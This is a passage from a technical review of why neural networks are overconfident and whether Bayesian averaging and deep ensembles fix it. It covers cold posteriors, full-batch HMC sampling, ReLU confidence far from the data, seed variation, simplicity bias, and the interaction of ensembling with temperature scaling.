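Wilson and Izmailov address the effect in the same paper that introduced the claim, and find it neither surprising nor discouraging. They recommend tempering (choosing a $T$ other than 1) as a further way to calibrate the average. They argue that every model is wrong in some respect and that a standard network's prior probably gives too much weight to functions unlike any realistic dataset, so it would be odd if $T = 1$ happened to be the best setting. They also reply to the objection that a cold posterior counts the data more than once. Choosing a prior to make the training labels most probable, as MacKay did,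 also uses the data twice, they argue, and Bayesian statisticians accept this.

Wilson and Izmailov also defended the Gaussian prior, which Wenzel and colleagues suspected. A network drawn at random from a wide Gaussian prior tends to put nearly all CIFAR-10 images in one class, which looks like an implausible belief about images. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced this with a prior variance of 10 and traced it to logits so large that the softmax saturated. With a smaller variance, the sampled networks spread their predictions over the classes. Even with the large variance, the average prediction of 200 sampled networks was roughly uniform across classes, and training examples quickly corrected the scale of the logits.

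Another reply is that some of the cold posterior effect may come from the sampler rather than the posterior. With few samples, a cold posterior can estimate the $T = 1$ answer better than sampling at $T = 1$ does. For example, the average of ten draws from a standard Gaussian in ten million dimensions lies about $\sqrt{10^7/10} = 1000$ from the true mean of zero. If the Gaussian is sharpened to $T = 0.01$, that distance falls to about 100.

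Later explanations focused on the labels, the training images and the prior. Aitchison argued in 2020 that image datasets are curated. Suppose an image enters a dataset only if three labellers independently agree on it. If each would choose "cat" with probability $p$, all three choose it with probability $p^3$, so the correct likelihood is the usual one cubed. This is the formula above with $T = 1/3$, so the "cold" posterior is the correct posterior for data curated this way.

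Data augmentation, the cropping and mirroring of training images, is a second possible cause of the cold posterior effect. It is not obvious how Bayes' rule should account for it, because a network sees many versions of each image while the likelihood counts the image once. Sharpening the posterior may compensate for this undercounting. Fortuin and colleagues found that priors modelled on the weights of trained networks improved predictions on several image datasets. These priors weakened the cold posterior effect in simple fully connected networks but slightly strengthened it in ResNets, so the choice of a Gaussian prior explains at most part of the effect.

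Each of these explanations defends averaging by changing the prior or the likelihood, which is legitimate because the guarantee assumes that both are correct. But if any failure of the average can be blamed on a bad prior, no experiment can count against the claim until someone commits to a prior beforehand. Good calibration after tempering is also not clear evidence that neglected solutions were the problem, because a $T$ chosen by cross-validation is a single number fitted to held-out labels, just like the divisor in temperature scaling.

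### Sampling the posterior of a full network

Much of this debate relied on samplers that need relatively little compute, which left open whether the posterior or its approximation was at fault. Izmailov and colleagues addressed that question in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-sized networks. They used the whole training set to calculate the slope of the loss at each step, whereas samplers that need less compute estimate it from a small batch of examples, which adds errors.

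*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment as the largest of its kind and reports that some chains took more than 60 million passes through CIFAR-10 to converge. The networks of Summers and Dinneen trained for 500 passes each, so 60 million passes would have been enough to train about 120,000 of them.

On ordinary test data, the resulting averages predicted better than single networks and deep ensembles. Izmailov and colleagues also found little sign of a cold posterior effect at $T = 1$ once they left out data augmentation, and concluded that augmentation had largely caused the effect. Both findings support the 2020 claim, because a better approximation to the average gave better predictions, and the strongest evidence against averaging depended on data augmentation, which fits poorly with Bayes' rule.

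The result reversed under dataset shift. The sampled averages did surprisingly badly on corrupted images, where deep ensembles had become known for doing well. In a follow-up the same year, Izmailov and colleagues offered an explanation that resembles the two-weight model. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect the training loss. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks those weights towards zero, but in the posterior they keep the distribution they had in the prior. Noise in the corners therefore has little effect on a conventionally trained network, but it changes the output of each sampled network in a different, arbitrary way.

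This result is hard to reconcile with the view that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average, at least for shifted inputs. If that approximation explained why ensembles performed well on corrupted inputs, a far closer approximation should have performed at least as well. Ensembles of conventionally trained networks seem to benefit from something the average lacks, such as a tendency to set unneeded weights near zero. One could again attribute this to a poor choice of prior, since a different prior could produce the same tendency.

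Jordahn and colleagues cite later work by Sharma and colleagues that questions whether even these chains explored the whole posterior. This caveat applies to both the good and the bad results. "Nearly exact" is a fair description for the toy regression but a more optimistic one for a ResNet.

### Exact predictions from a simplified prior

Fisher and Marzouk avoided the sampling problem by simplifying the prior. In their regression networks, the weights before the last layer could take only a finite list of values, $\Theta_1$ to $\Theta_J$. The last layer kept an ordinary Gaussian prior. Once the inner weights are fixed, the last layer is a linear regression with an exact solution, so the full average is a finite sum:

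$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} P(\Theta_j \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D, \Theta_j)$$

Each term is a Gaussian, weighted by how well its inner weights account for the training data.

In the first experiments, the list held 200,000 random weight settings for a network with one hidden layer. Many of them often contributed to the combined prediction. With ten input dimensions and certain sizes of network and training set, up to 98% of the settings had a weight in the average above one in a million. The combined prediction frequently had several peaks, which means settings with comparable support from the data gave clearly different answers for the same new input. With more input dimensions and about as many training examples as hidden units, a single setting often dominated.

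That dominance might have arisen only because the settings were drawn at random, so Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 settings to fit the training data equally well. These differed by more than the order or scale of their hidden units. Separate peaks then appeared even where a single setting had dominated before. A method that covers only one peak would be overconfident relative to the full average, in line with the 2020 argument.

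The same experiments cast doubt on Bayesian averaging as a remedy. When Fisher and Marzouk enlarged the training set, the input dimension and the network in proportion, the spread of the exact Bayesian prediction did not shrink, and in the cases they plotted, it grew. This happened because the larger network had new degrees of freedom that were constrained by the prior and not by the data. Fisher and Marzouk conclude that the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated.

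They didn't measure calibration, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the spread alone. A wide prediction is correct if the prior describes the problem and the data leave the answer open. But trained networks are usually right on familiar images, so that much doubt would look excessive there, and underconfidence is the more plausible failure. The finite list also limits the result, because a continuous prior might fill the gaps between peaks, although the overall spread would still exceed that of any one setting.

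### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

According to the 2020 account, adding the uncertainty around each solution to an ensemble should help, as MultiSWAG appeared to show. Jordahn and colleagues tested this more broadly, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film-review sentiment and prediction of a molecular property. They trained each network 30 times and added local uncertainty to each trained network in three ways: SWAG, a Laplace approximation of the last layer, and the same approximation transformed by a normalizing flow, a learned transformation, to fit the posterior more closely. They also included SWA, which uses SWAG's mean weights without its spread.

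They used these to build ensembles of 2 to 20 members and ranked the five methods from 1 (best) to 5. The table gives average ranks across datasets.

| Method | NLL: 1 member | NLL: 5 | NLL: 20 | ECE: 1 member | ECE: 5 | ECE: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
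| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For a single network, every method that included local uncertainty beat the plain network on both measures. Since the alternatives these methods consider all lie around one solution, this supports the broad version of the claim, that trusting one estimate is a mistake, without requiring separate modes. It isn't a clean test, because Jordahn and colleagues tuned each local method on held-out data, which they point out is itself a form of calibration.

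With more members, the order reversed. At 20 members, the plain ensembles ranked best on both NLL and ECE, followed by SWA, which also has no local spread. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, and some of the Bayesian ensembles remained slightly ahead on the molecular data. But the trend is evidence against the idea that a more complete average must be better. The Bayesian ensembles kept a small lead in detecting unfamiliar inputs, but their predictions on familiar inputs were worse.

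Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Drawing more samples from each member made no difference beyond 200 in total. Letting the members of an image ensemble have unequal weights didn't help either, because the best weights were almost exactly equal. Equal weights therefore seem to do no harm, at least for prediction, which answers a possible objection that deep ensembles count every mode equally whatever its posterior probability.

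Multiplying the spread around each CIFAR solution by a factor below 1 did improve NLL in nearly every case. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, a reduced but nonzero spread beat both the full spread and the plain ensemble, though the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. As with cold posteriors, some spread can be useful, but the prescribed amount is usually too large.

The approximations may be to blame, since SWAG and Laplace force a Gaussian shape on the posterior, and two of the three methods treat every layer but the last as certain. The prior may also be at fault, as may the practice of tuning members one at a time. Jordahn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an average of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident, because each member's confidence already matches its accuracy and averaging over their disagreements lowers it further. If so, plain ensembles are well calibrated partly because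 their members are overconfident and averaging lowers that confidence by roughly the right amount.

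## Inputs unlike the training data, from 2019

Jordahn and colleagues ranked their ensembles on inputs similar to the training data, where that data largely determines the answer. If ignoring other solutions causes overconfidence, it should do so on unfamiliar inputs, where the data constrains the function least. The clearest theoretical result about such inputs concerns a single network.

### Confidence along a ray

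Many image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network made of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it away from the data along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one.

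From that point on, each logit grows or falls at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling. The proof does not cover vision transformers because attention is not piecewise linear.

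The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. The result holds for almost every direction, except for rare ones in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the slopes, so the network reaches the same confidence about twice as far out.

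Scaling is less straightforward for images, because pixel values have a maximum that a scaled image soon exceeds. Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale random noise before a network gave some class 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid range, at least 98.7% still received confidence above 95%. Such images will rarely appear in use, and photographs of house numbers are a more realistic test. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.80 on those photographs, compared with 0.95 on its own test set.

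Using a single solution is not enough to make a network extremely confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues give a counterexample, the radial basis function network. Its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, and the bumps fade with distance. Far from the data all the logits approach zero, so each of ten classes gets a probability of about 0.1, and a single trained network is almost as uncertain as it can be. The extreme confidence of ReLU networks therefore depends on the kind of function they compute.

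### What a vote can and cannot do

An average over several runs might still help, and the theorem shows by how much. Far enough along the ray, each member gives nearly all its probability to one class, so averaging the probabilities amounts to counting votes. If $M_k$ of the $M$ members end up predicting class $k$, then for almost every direction

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty}\; \max_k\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(k \mid \alpha x, w_m) = \max_k \frac{M_k}{M}$$

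If five networks split three to two, their combined limiting confidence is 0.6, but if all five agree, it is 1, the same as for a single network.

The same ensemble can become uncertain in one direction and certain in another. For example, if the output of the two-weight model is a logit, an ensemble can average the probabilities given by the solutions (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5). For the input $\alpha(-1, 2)$, their logits are $\alpha$ and $-3.5\alpha$, so the average probability tends to one half as $\alpha$ grows. For the input $\alpha(1, 1)$, both logits are $2\alpha$, so the average tends to one.

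The protection also depends on averaging probabilities rather than logits. An average of piecewise linear logits is itself piecewise linear, so the theorem applies to it as it does to a single network. Fang and colleagues combined runs by averaging logits or internal features, and found that this improved the detection of unfamiliar photographs and made it depend less on the seed. Their result doesn't conflict with the theorem, because ordinary photographs are far from the limit the theorem describes.

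### A spread of weights around one solution

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that two-class networks can keep their confidence below 1 without separate training runs.

1. Put a Gaussian over the weights, centred on the trained ones.
2. Treat the network as linear in its weights near that centre. The logit for any input then has a Gaussian distribution too, with the trained network's logit $a$ as its mean and some variance $s^2$.
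3. Approximate the average probability by $\sigma\!\left(a/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}\right)$, the formula behind MacKay's moderated outputs.
4. Scale the input by $\alpha$. Far from the data, $a$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$. So does $s$, because a given change in the weights has a larger effect on the logit when the input is larger.
5. The 1 under the root becomes negligible, $\alpha$ cancels, and the confidence settles at a value below 1.

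Suppose the logit has a mean of $3\alpha$ and a standard deviation of $2\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the trained network's confidence is 0.95 and the average's is 0.87. At $\alpha = 10$, the trained network's confidence is within one part in a trillion of 1, while the average's is 0.92 and rises no further, no matter how far the input moves.

This limit also amounts to a vote, because without the approximation in step 3 it would be the share of the Gaussian's weight settings whose logit has the majority sign, or 93% in the example. A Gaussian around one solution gives some probability to every weight setting, including those whose logit has the opposite sign, so its vote is never unanimous. In this extreme case, a deep ensemble has no such guarantee, because a handful of trained networks can easily all agree, even if they come from separate modes.

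Kristiadi and colleagues then proved that it is enough to put the Gaussian over the last layer alone and keep all the earlier weights fixed. The limiting confidence is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the trained last-layer weight vector and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the Gaussian's variance in its narrowest direction. If the standard deviation in that direction equals the length of the weight vector, the bound is 0.83. If it is a tenth of that length, the bound is 0.9999999. So the theorem promises a limit below 1 but not a low one. With a Laplace approximation, a wider prior lowers confidence far away, but it also lowers confidence near the training data and can make the network underconfident there.

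Kristiadi and colleagues call the missing weight uncertainty the primary cause of this kind of overconfidence. That supports the broad version of the 2020 claim, but not the version that needs many separate solutions. Even the support for the broad version is weaker than it seems, because the theorems don't require the Gaussian to be a posterior. The bound comes from the shape of the distribution and holds for any sufficiently wide Gaussian, even one whose weight settings fit the training data badly, so it doesn't necessarily reflect plausible alternative explanations of the data.

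Training a single network differently can also reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, altered each one slightly to make the network as confident as possible, and trained the network to be uncertain about the result. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on images of house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. Average confidence stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images. The network could still reach 99.9% confidence on scaled noise, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

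### Equal scores, different behaviour

The CIFAR-100 result matters more in practice than the limit does, since people rarely feed a network scaled noise. They feed it photographs from a new camera or of objects in odd positions. To examine how runs differ on inputs like these, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different seeds and fine-tuned one pretrained BiT network 30 times, varying the seed and the initialization of the new weights. The stress tests were heavily corrupted ImageNet images and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

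| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 runs | 30 BiT runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNets' accuracies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones, so nobody could have used it to pick the better runs.

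Disagreement also rose, as the multiplicity explanation predicts. Two ResNets predicted different classes for 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%.

But the same figures show that shared mistakes also become common. Two ResNets agreed on 49.1% of ObjectNet images, but both could have been right on at most about 25.9%. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%, compared with at least 8% on ordinary ImageNet images. For BiT, the minimum rises from 7% on ImageNet to 23% on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues did not report how confident the networks were in these mistakes.

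They did look at calibration in a medical case. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye, varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. Performance varied more between networks on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. For two of the networks, calibration curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. This is direct evidence that the choice of solution can affect calibration on unfamiliar inputs, although it rests on two networks and 287 photographs.

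In a third case, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. Ratings from all 100 networks matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether the networks relied on gender stereotypes, for example by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". For each profession, they compared the difference between these two ratings with the share of its workers who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks.

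The seed affected how strongly a network relied on the stereotype, but all 100 networks relied on it to some extent, and so would their average. D'Amour and colleagues describe variation between seeds as a conservative indicator of how much the data leave undetermined. A set of runs shows some of the available solutions, and there may be others that ordinary training almost never finds.

### When every run learns the same feature

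Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew what the other solutions were. In one dataset, each example consisted of 50 numbers, any of which was enough to identify its class. For one of the numbers, a single threshold separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a network needed four thresholds to separate them.

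Shah and colleagues shuffled some of the numbers between test examples to find out which ones a trained network used. They measured the effect with a ranking score that is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Shuffling the easy number reduced the score to about 0.5, while shuffling all 49 harder ones left it at 1 and barely changed the logits. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and one type of network still did not use the harder numbers when there were 249 of them.

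When Shah and colleagues removed the easy number, networks learned the harder ones and reached 100% accuracy. Solutions that use the harder numbers therefore exist and fit the data perfectly, but random seeds didn't lead to them. Making the random starting weights ten times larger or smaller didn't change this. When training started from a network that had already learned a harder number, the trained network kept some of its reliance on that number.

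They found the same bias with images. Each image in one class showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other showed a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Replacing the photograph left the logits essentially unchanged. A 0 above a truck would therefore get the same confident answer as a 0 above a car, even though the truck belongs to the other class. Every training run would give that answer, so an ensemble would be just as confident.

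Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two further datasets. In the first, the easy number identified the class only 75% of the time, while the harder ones always identified it. Each network relied on the easy number and scored about 75%. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks also scored about 75%, because their members made the same mistakes. In the second dataset, all the numbers were equally hard to use. Networks trained from different seeds relied on different numbers, and averaging five networks improved accuracy by about 15%, while averaging ten improved it by about 20%.

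The ensembles failed in one case and worked in the other because the datasets differed in how easy their features were to learn. Changing the random seed changes which feature a network learns when several are about equally easy, but has little effect when one is much easier than the rest. Disagreement between runs therefore underestimates how many answers the data allow, most of all where an easy feature stops being reliable.

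How far this applies to real data is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. In BERT, the seed changed how much the model relied on stereotypes, which suggests that natural data are usually less extreme. Still, networks must share some confident mistakes on natural data, like those of the ensembles that Ovadia and colleagues tested on unknown bacteria.

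### Forcing solutions to differ

If different random seeds don't produce alternative solutions, researchers can train for them directly. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest. A network can learn to recognize the drain instead of the disease, and it will then do worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. They argue that an ensemble doesn't avoid this because each member has the same bias towards simple functions.

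Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data. The heads must also make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled examples from the setting where the network will be used. For heads with predictions $\hat{y}_i$, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_i \text{cross-entropy}_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i;\, \hat{y}_j)$$

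where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one prediction reveals about another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, while the unlabelled photographs show both animals on both backgrounds in equal numbers. If both heads classify by background, their mutual information on the unlabelled photographs is 0.69. If one of them reverses its answers on these photographs, the heads always disagree, but their mutual information is still 0.69 because each head's answers can be predicted from the other's. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, their mutual information is zero. Lee and colleagues therefore penalize dependence rather than simply reward disagreement, because a head could disagree without learning a new feature.

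DivDis then uses a few labels from the new setting to choose which head to keep. These labels are for the examples where the heads disagree most, such as a cow on sand. In tests where a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four such labels beat two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, DivDis improved accuracy on the worst-affected group by more than 15% when nobody had labelled the backgrounds for tuning.

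These results show that ordinary training misses some useful solutions. They don't show that including those solutions would give calibrated probabilities, because DivDis selects one head and discards the rest. DivDis also needs unlabelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Averaging the two heads instead of selecting one would give a probability of about one half that a cow on sand is a cow, which is much better than certainty that it is a camel. But one half is correct only if the two rules should be weighted equally, and the training photographs can't be used to determine that because both rules fit them perfectly.

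## How much overconfidence disagreement accounts for, from 2020

Without labels from the new setting, nobody can say how much weight each rule deserves for a cow on sand. Familiar inputs have labels, so researchers can measure how much averaging the networks' predictions reduces their overconfidence. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) gives an exact formula for tasks with two classes.

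### A formula for two classes

Let $p$ be the probability that a network gives to class A, and let $y$ be 1 if A is the true class and 0 otherwise. Rahaman and Thiery define the network's deviation from calibration as

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

The term $(y-p)^2$ is the network's squared error, and $p(1-p)$ is the squared error we would expect if $p$ were the right probability. An overconfident network makes larger errors than its probabilities imply, so its deviation is positive, while an underconfident network's is negative.

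Since $y$ is 0 or 1, $y^2 = y$, and the expression in brackets simplifies to $(2p-1)(p-y)$. Whichever class the network predicts, this equals $(2c-1)(c-a)$, where $c$ is its confidence and $a$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. Over a group of predictions with the same confidence, the average of $a$ is their accuracy. The deviation is therefore an average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by $2c-1$, which gives more weight to confident predictions. The weight is 0.9 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.1 at 0.55.

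Every calibrated network has a deviation of zero, but some badly calibrated networks do too, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Suppose a network has confidence 0.9 on half its inputs and is right on 80% of them, and has confidence 0.7 on the other half and is right on 90% of them. The halves contribute $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ and $0.4 \times (-0.2) = -0.08$, so the deviation is zero even though the ECE is 15%.

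The effect of averaging $M$ networks follows in three steps.

1. Multiply out the deviation to get the mean of $y - p - 2yp + 2p^2$.
2. Replace $p$ with the ensemble's probability $\bar p$. The terms in $p$ and $yp$ come out the same as if we had averaged the networks' separate deviations.
3. The squared term does not, because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. The difference is the variance of the networks' probabilities.

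The result is

$$D(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D(p_m) \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_m(p_m)\right]$$

The variance counts twice because averaging lowers the squared error by the variance and raises $p(1-p)$ by the same amount. Half of the correction comes from better predictions and half from lower confidence.

A made-up example shows how much difference the disagreement makes. Class A is the true class for 77% of a large group of inputs. Each network gives 0.95 to the class it predicts and 0.05 to the other. A network that predicts A has a deviation of $0.9 \times (0.95 - 0.77) = 0.162$. A network that predicts the other class is right only 23% of the time, so its deviation is $0.9 \times (0.95 - 0.23) = 0.648$.

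| Share of networks that predict A | Average deviation of the networks | Removed by averaging | Left in the ensemble | Ensemble's probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.259 | 0.259 (100%) | 0 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 0.186 | 0.077 (41%) | 0.109 | 0.905 |
| 100% | 0.162 | 0 (0%) | 0.162 | 0.95 |

In the 80% case, the variance is $0.9^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.1296$, which is exactly half the average deviation. The ensemble gives A a probability of 0.77, which is correct. When all the networks agree, averaging has no effect, although each network is as confident as before.

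The percentages measure how much of the deviation averaging removes, which doesn't establish what caused the overconfidence. For one thing, they depend on the measure. In the 95% case, averaging removes 41% of the deviation but only 35% of the plain gap between average confidence and accuracy. They can also exceed 100%. If 70% of the networks predict A, averaging removes 111% of the deviation and leaves the ensemble underconfident, with a probability of 0.68 for A.

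A more serious problem is that a different remedy can remove the same deviation. Suppose that in the 80% case every network is in the minority on a fifth of the inputs. Each network is then right 66% of the time, and dividing its logits by 4.4 would lower its confidence from 0.95 to 0.66, which would also remove the whole average deviation. Disagreement and the scale of the logits each account for all of the overconfidence in this example, so neither figure can be one cause's share of it.

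### Averaging networks that are already calibrated

Applying both remedies in that example makes the ensemble underconfident by 17 points. The scaled networks give A a probability of 0.66 or 0.34, which averages to 0.60, but A is still right 77% of the time. More generally, the formula implies that if every network has a deviation of zero, the ensemble's deviation is minus twice the variance, which is negative whenever any two networks differ.

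Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove a related result about average confidence and overall accuracy for any number of classes. An ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. If the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average, as ensembles usually are, must therefore be underconfident by at least the amount of accuracy it gains.

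The conflict arises only for the predicted class. If each network's average probability for "cat" matches the share of cats in the data, the ensemble's average probability does too.

Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with ResNets trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
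| Single network, temperature scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of unscaled networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Average of scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average of unscaled networks, then scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Averaging the unscaled networks reduced ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%, but it probably turned their overconfidence into underconfidence. The single networks' average confidence was at most 80.6%, and the ensemble's cannot have been higher. Since the ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, it was overconfident by at most 2.2 points on average, too little to explain an ECE of 5.9%. Rahaman and Thiery also report that the best temperature for an ensemble was below 1 in all their experiments, meaning that its predictions needed to be more confident.

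If the errors in confidence were all in the same direction, averaging turned 9.8 points of overconfidence into 5.9 points of underconfidence. About half of that shift came from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence, much as in the two-class formula.

So the networks disagreed more than enough to cancel the overconfidence on this dataset. This supports the 2020 claim, since the neglected solutions could account for all the missing uncertainty. But part of the disagreement came from the inflated logits, which turn small differences between networks into large differences in probability. Averaging lowers the Brier score by exactly the total variance of the class probabilities, so the table implies a variance of 0.103 among the unscaled networks and 0.065 among the scaled ones. Temperature scaling removed more than a third of the variance without changing any network's predicted class.

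The order of averaging and temperature scaling matters for the same reason. Rahaman and Thiery compared scaling each network separately before averaging, scaling the average, and scaling all the networks by one shared temperature chosen to make their average as good as possible. The last two worked about equally well, and both beat the first. The shared temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident, as they must be for their average to be calibrated.

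They suggest, but didn't test, that a similar mechanism may explain the cold posterior effect, in which Bayesian averages improved when researchers narrowed the spread of the weights. This is plausible because both corrections make an underconfident average more certain.

### What is left after temperature scaling

An ensemble may do better than an unscaled single network because it contains better information about each input, or just because its logits are on a better scale. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers should compare methods by NLL only after giving each one its own best temperature. Deep ensembles still did better than single networks in the paper's comparisons.

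Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 results show how much of an ensemble's gain on each metric can remain after this correction. Without scaling, the ensemble's NLL was 0.388 lower than a single network's. With both scaled, it was 0.300 lower, so 77% of the gain remained. For the Brier score, 90% remained. None of the ECE gain remained, because the scaled ensemble's ECE was 3.4% and the scaled single network's was 2.1%.

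Once the single networks had suitable temperatures, averaging them didn't improve calibration, though the ensemble was still right more often and better at separating likely from unlikely classes. This result counts against multiplicity as an explanation of average overconfidence on familiar inputs, but one result on one dataset can't settle the matter. The table also gives no margin of error for the ensembles, and a 1.3-point difference in ECE could partly reflect the choice of bins.

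Wu and Gales also used CIFAR-100, with ensembles of ten networks for each of four designs. The table shows the ensembles' ECE before scaling, after scaling with one temperature, and after scaling with six temperatures for different ranges of confidence.

| Networks in the ensemble | Accuracy | Unscaled | One temperature | Six temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 11.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
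| DenseNet, 100 layers | 81.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet, 121 layers | 82.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 83.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Disagreement among the 121-layer DenseNets roughly offset their overconfidence, so scaling didn't help them. The LeNet ensemble was far from calibrated. Guo and colleagues had found LeNet, an old design, to be fairly well calibrated on its own, so averaging had little overconfidence to remove and presumably made the ensemble underconfident.

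The training procedure does not make the disagreement between runs match each run's overconfidence. The two match closely for some designs and poorly for others, which would be surprising if a single network were overconfident only because it leaves out this disagreement.

### Training that lowers confidence first

How much overconfidence averaging can remove also depends on how the networks were trained. Mixup, a common technique for image classifiers, blends pairs of training images and their labels. For example, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Networks trained on such labels tend to be less confident.

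Rahaman and Thiery studied mixup mainly with small training sets, such as 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, and averaged the predictions of 30 networks at a time. In one comparison, the individual networks were underconfident on CIFAR-10, overconfident on CIFAR-100 and nearly calibrated on a set of dog photographs. Averaging lowered confidence in all three cases, so it improved calibration only on CIFAR-100.

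Bayesian methods that sample around one solution behaved the same way. With mixup and the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging 20 networks raised ECE from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% for Monte Carlo dropout. Averaging worsened calibration because the networks were already underconfident.

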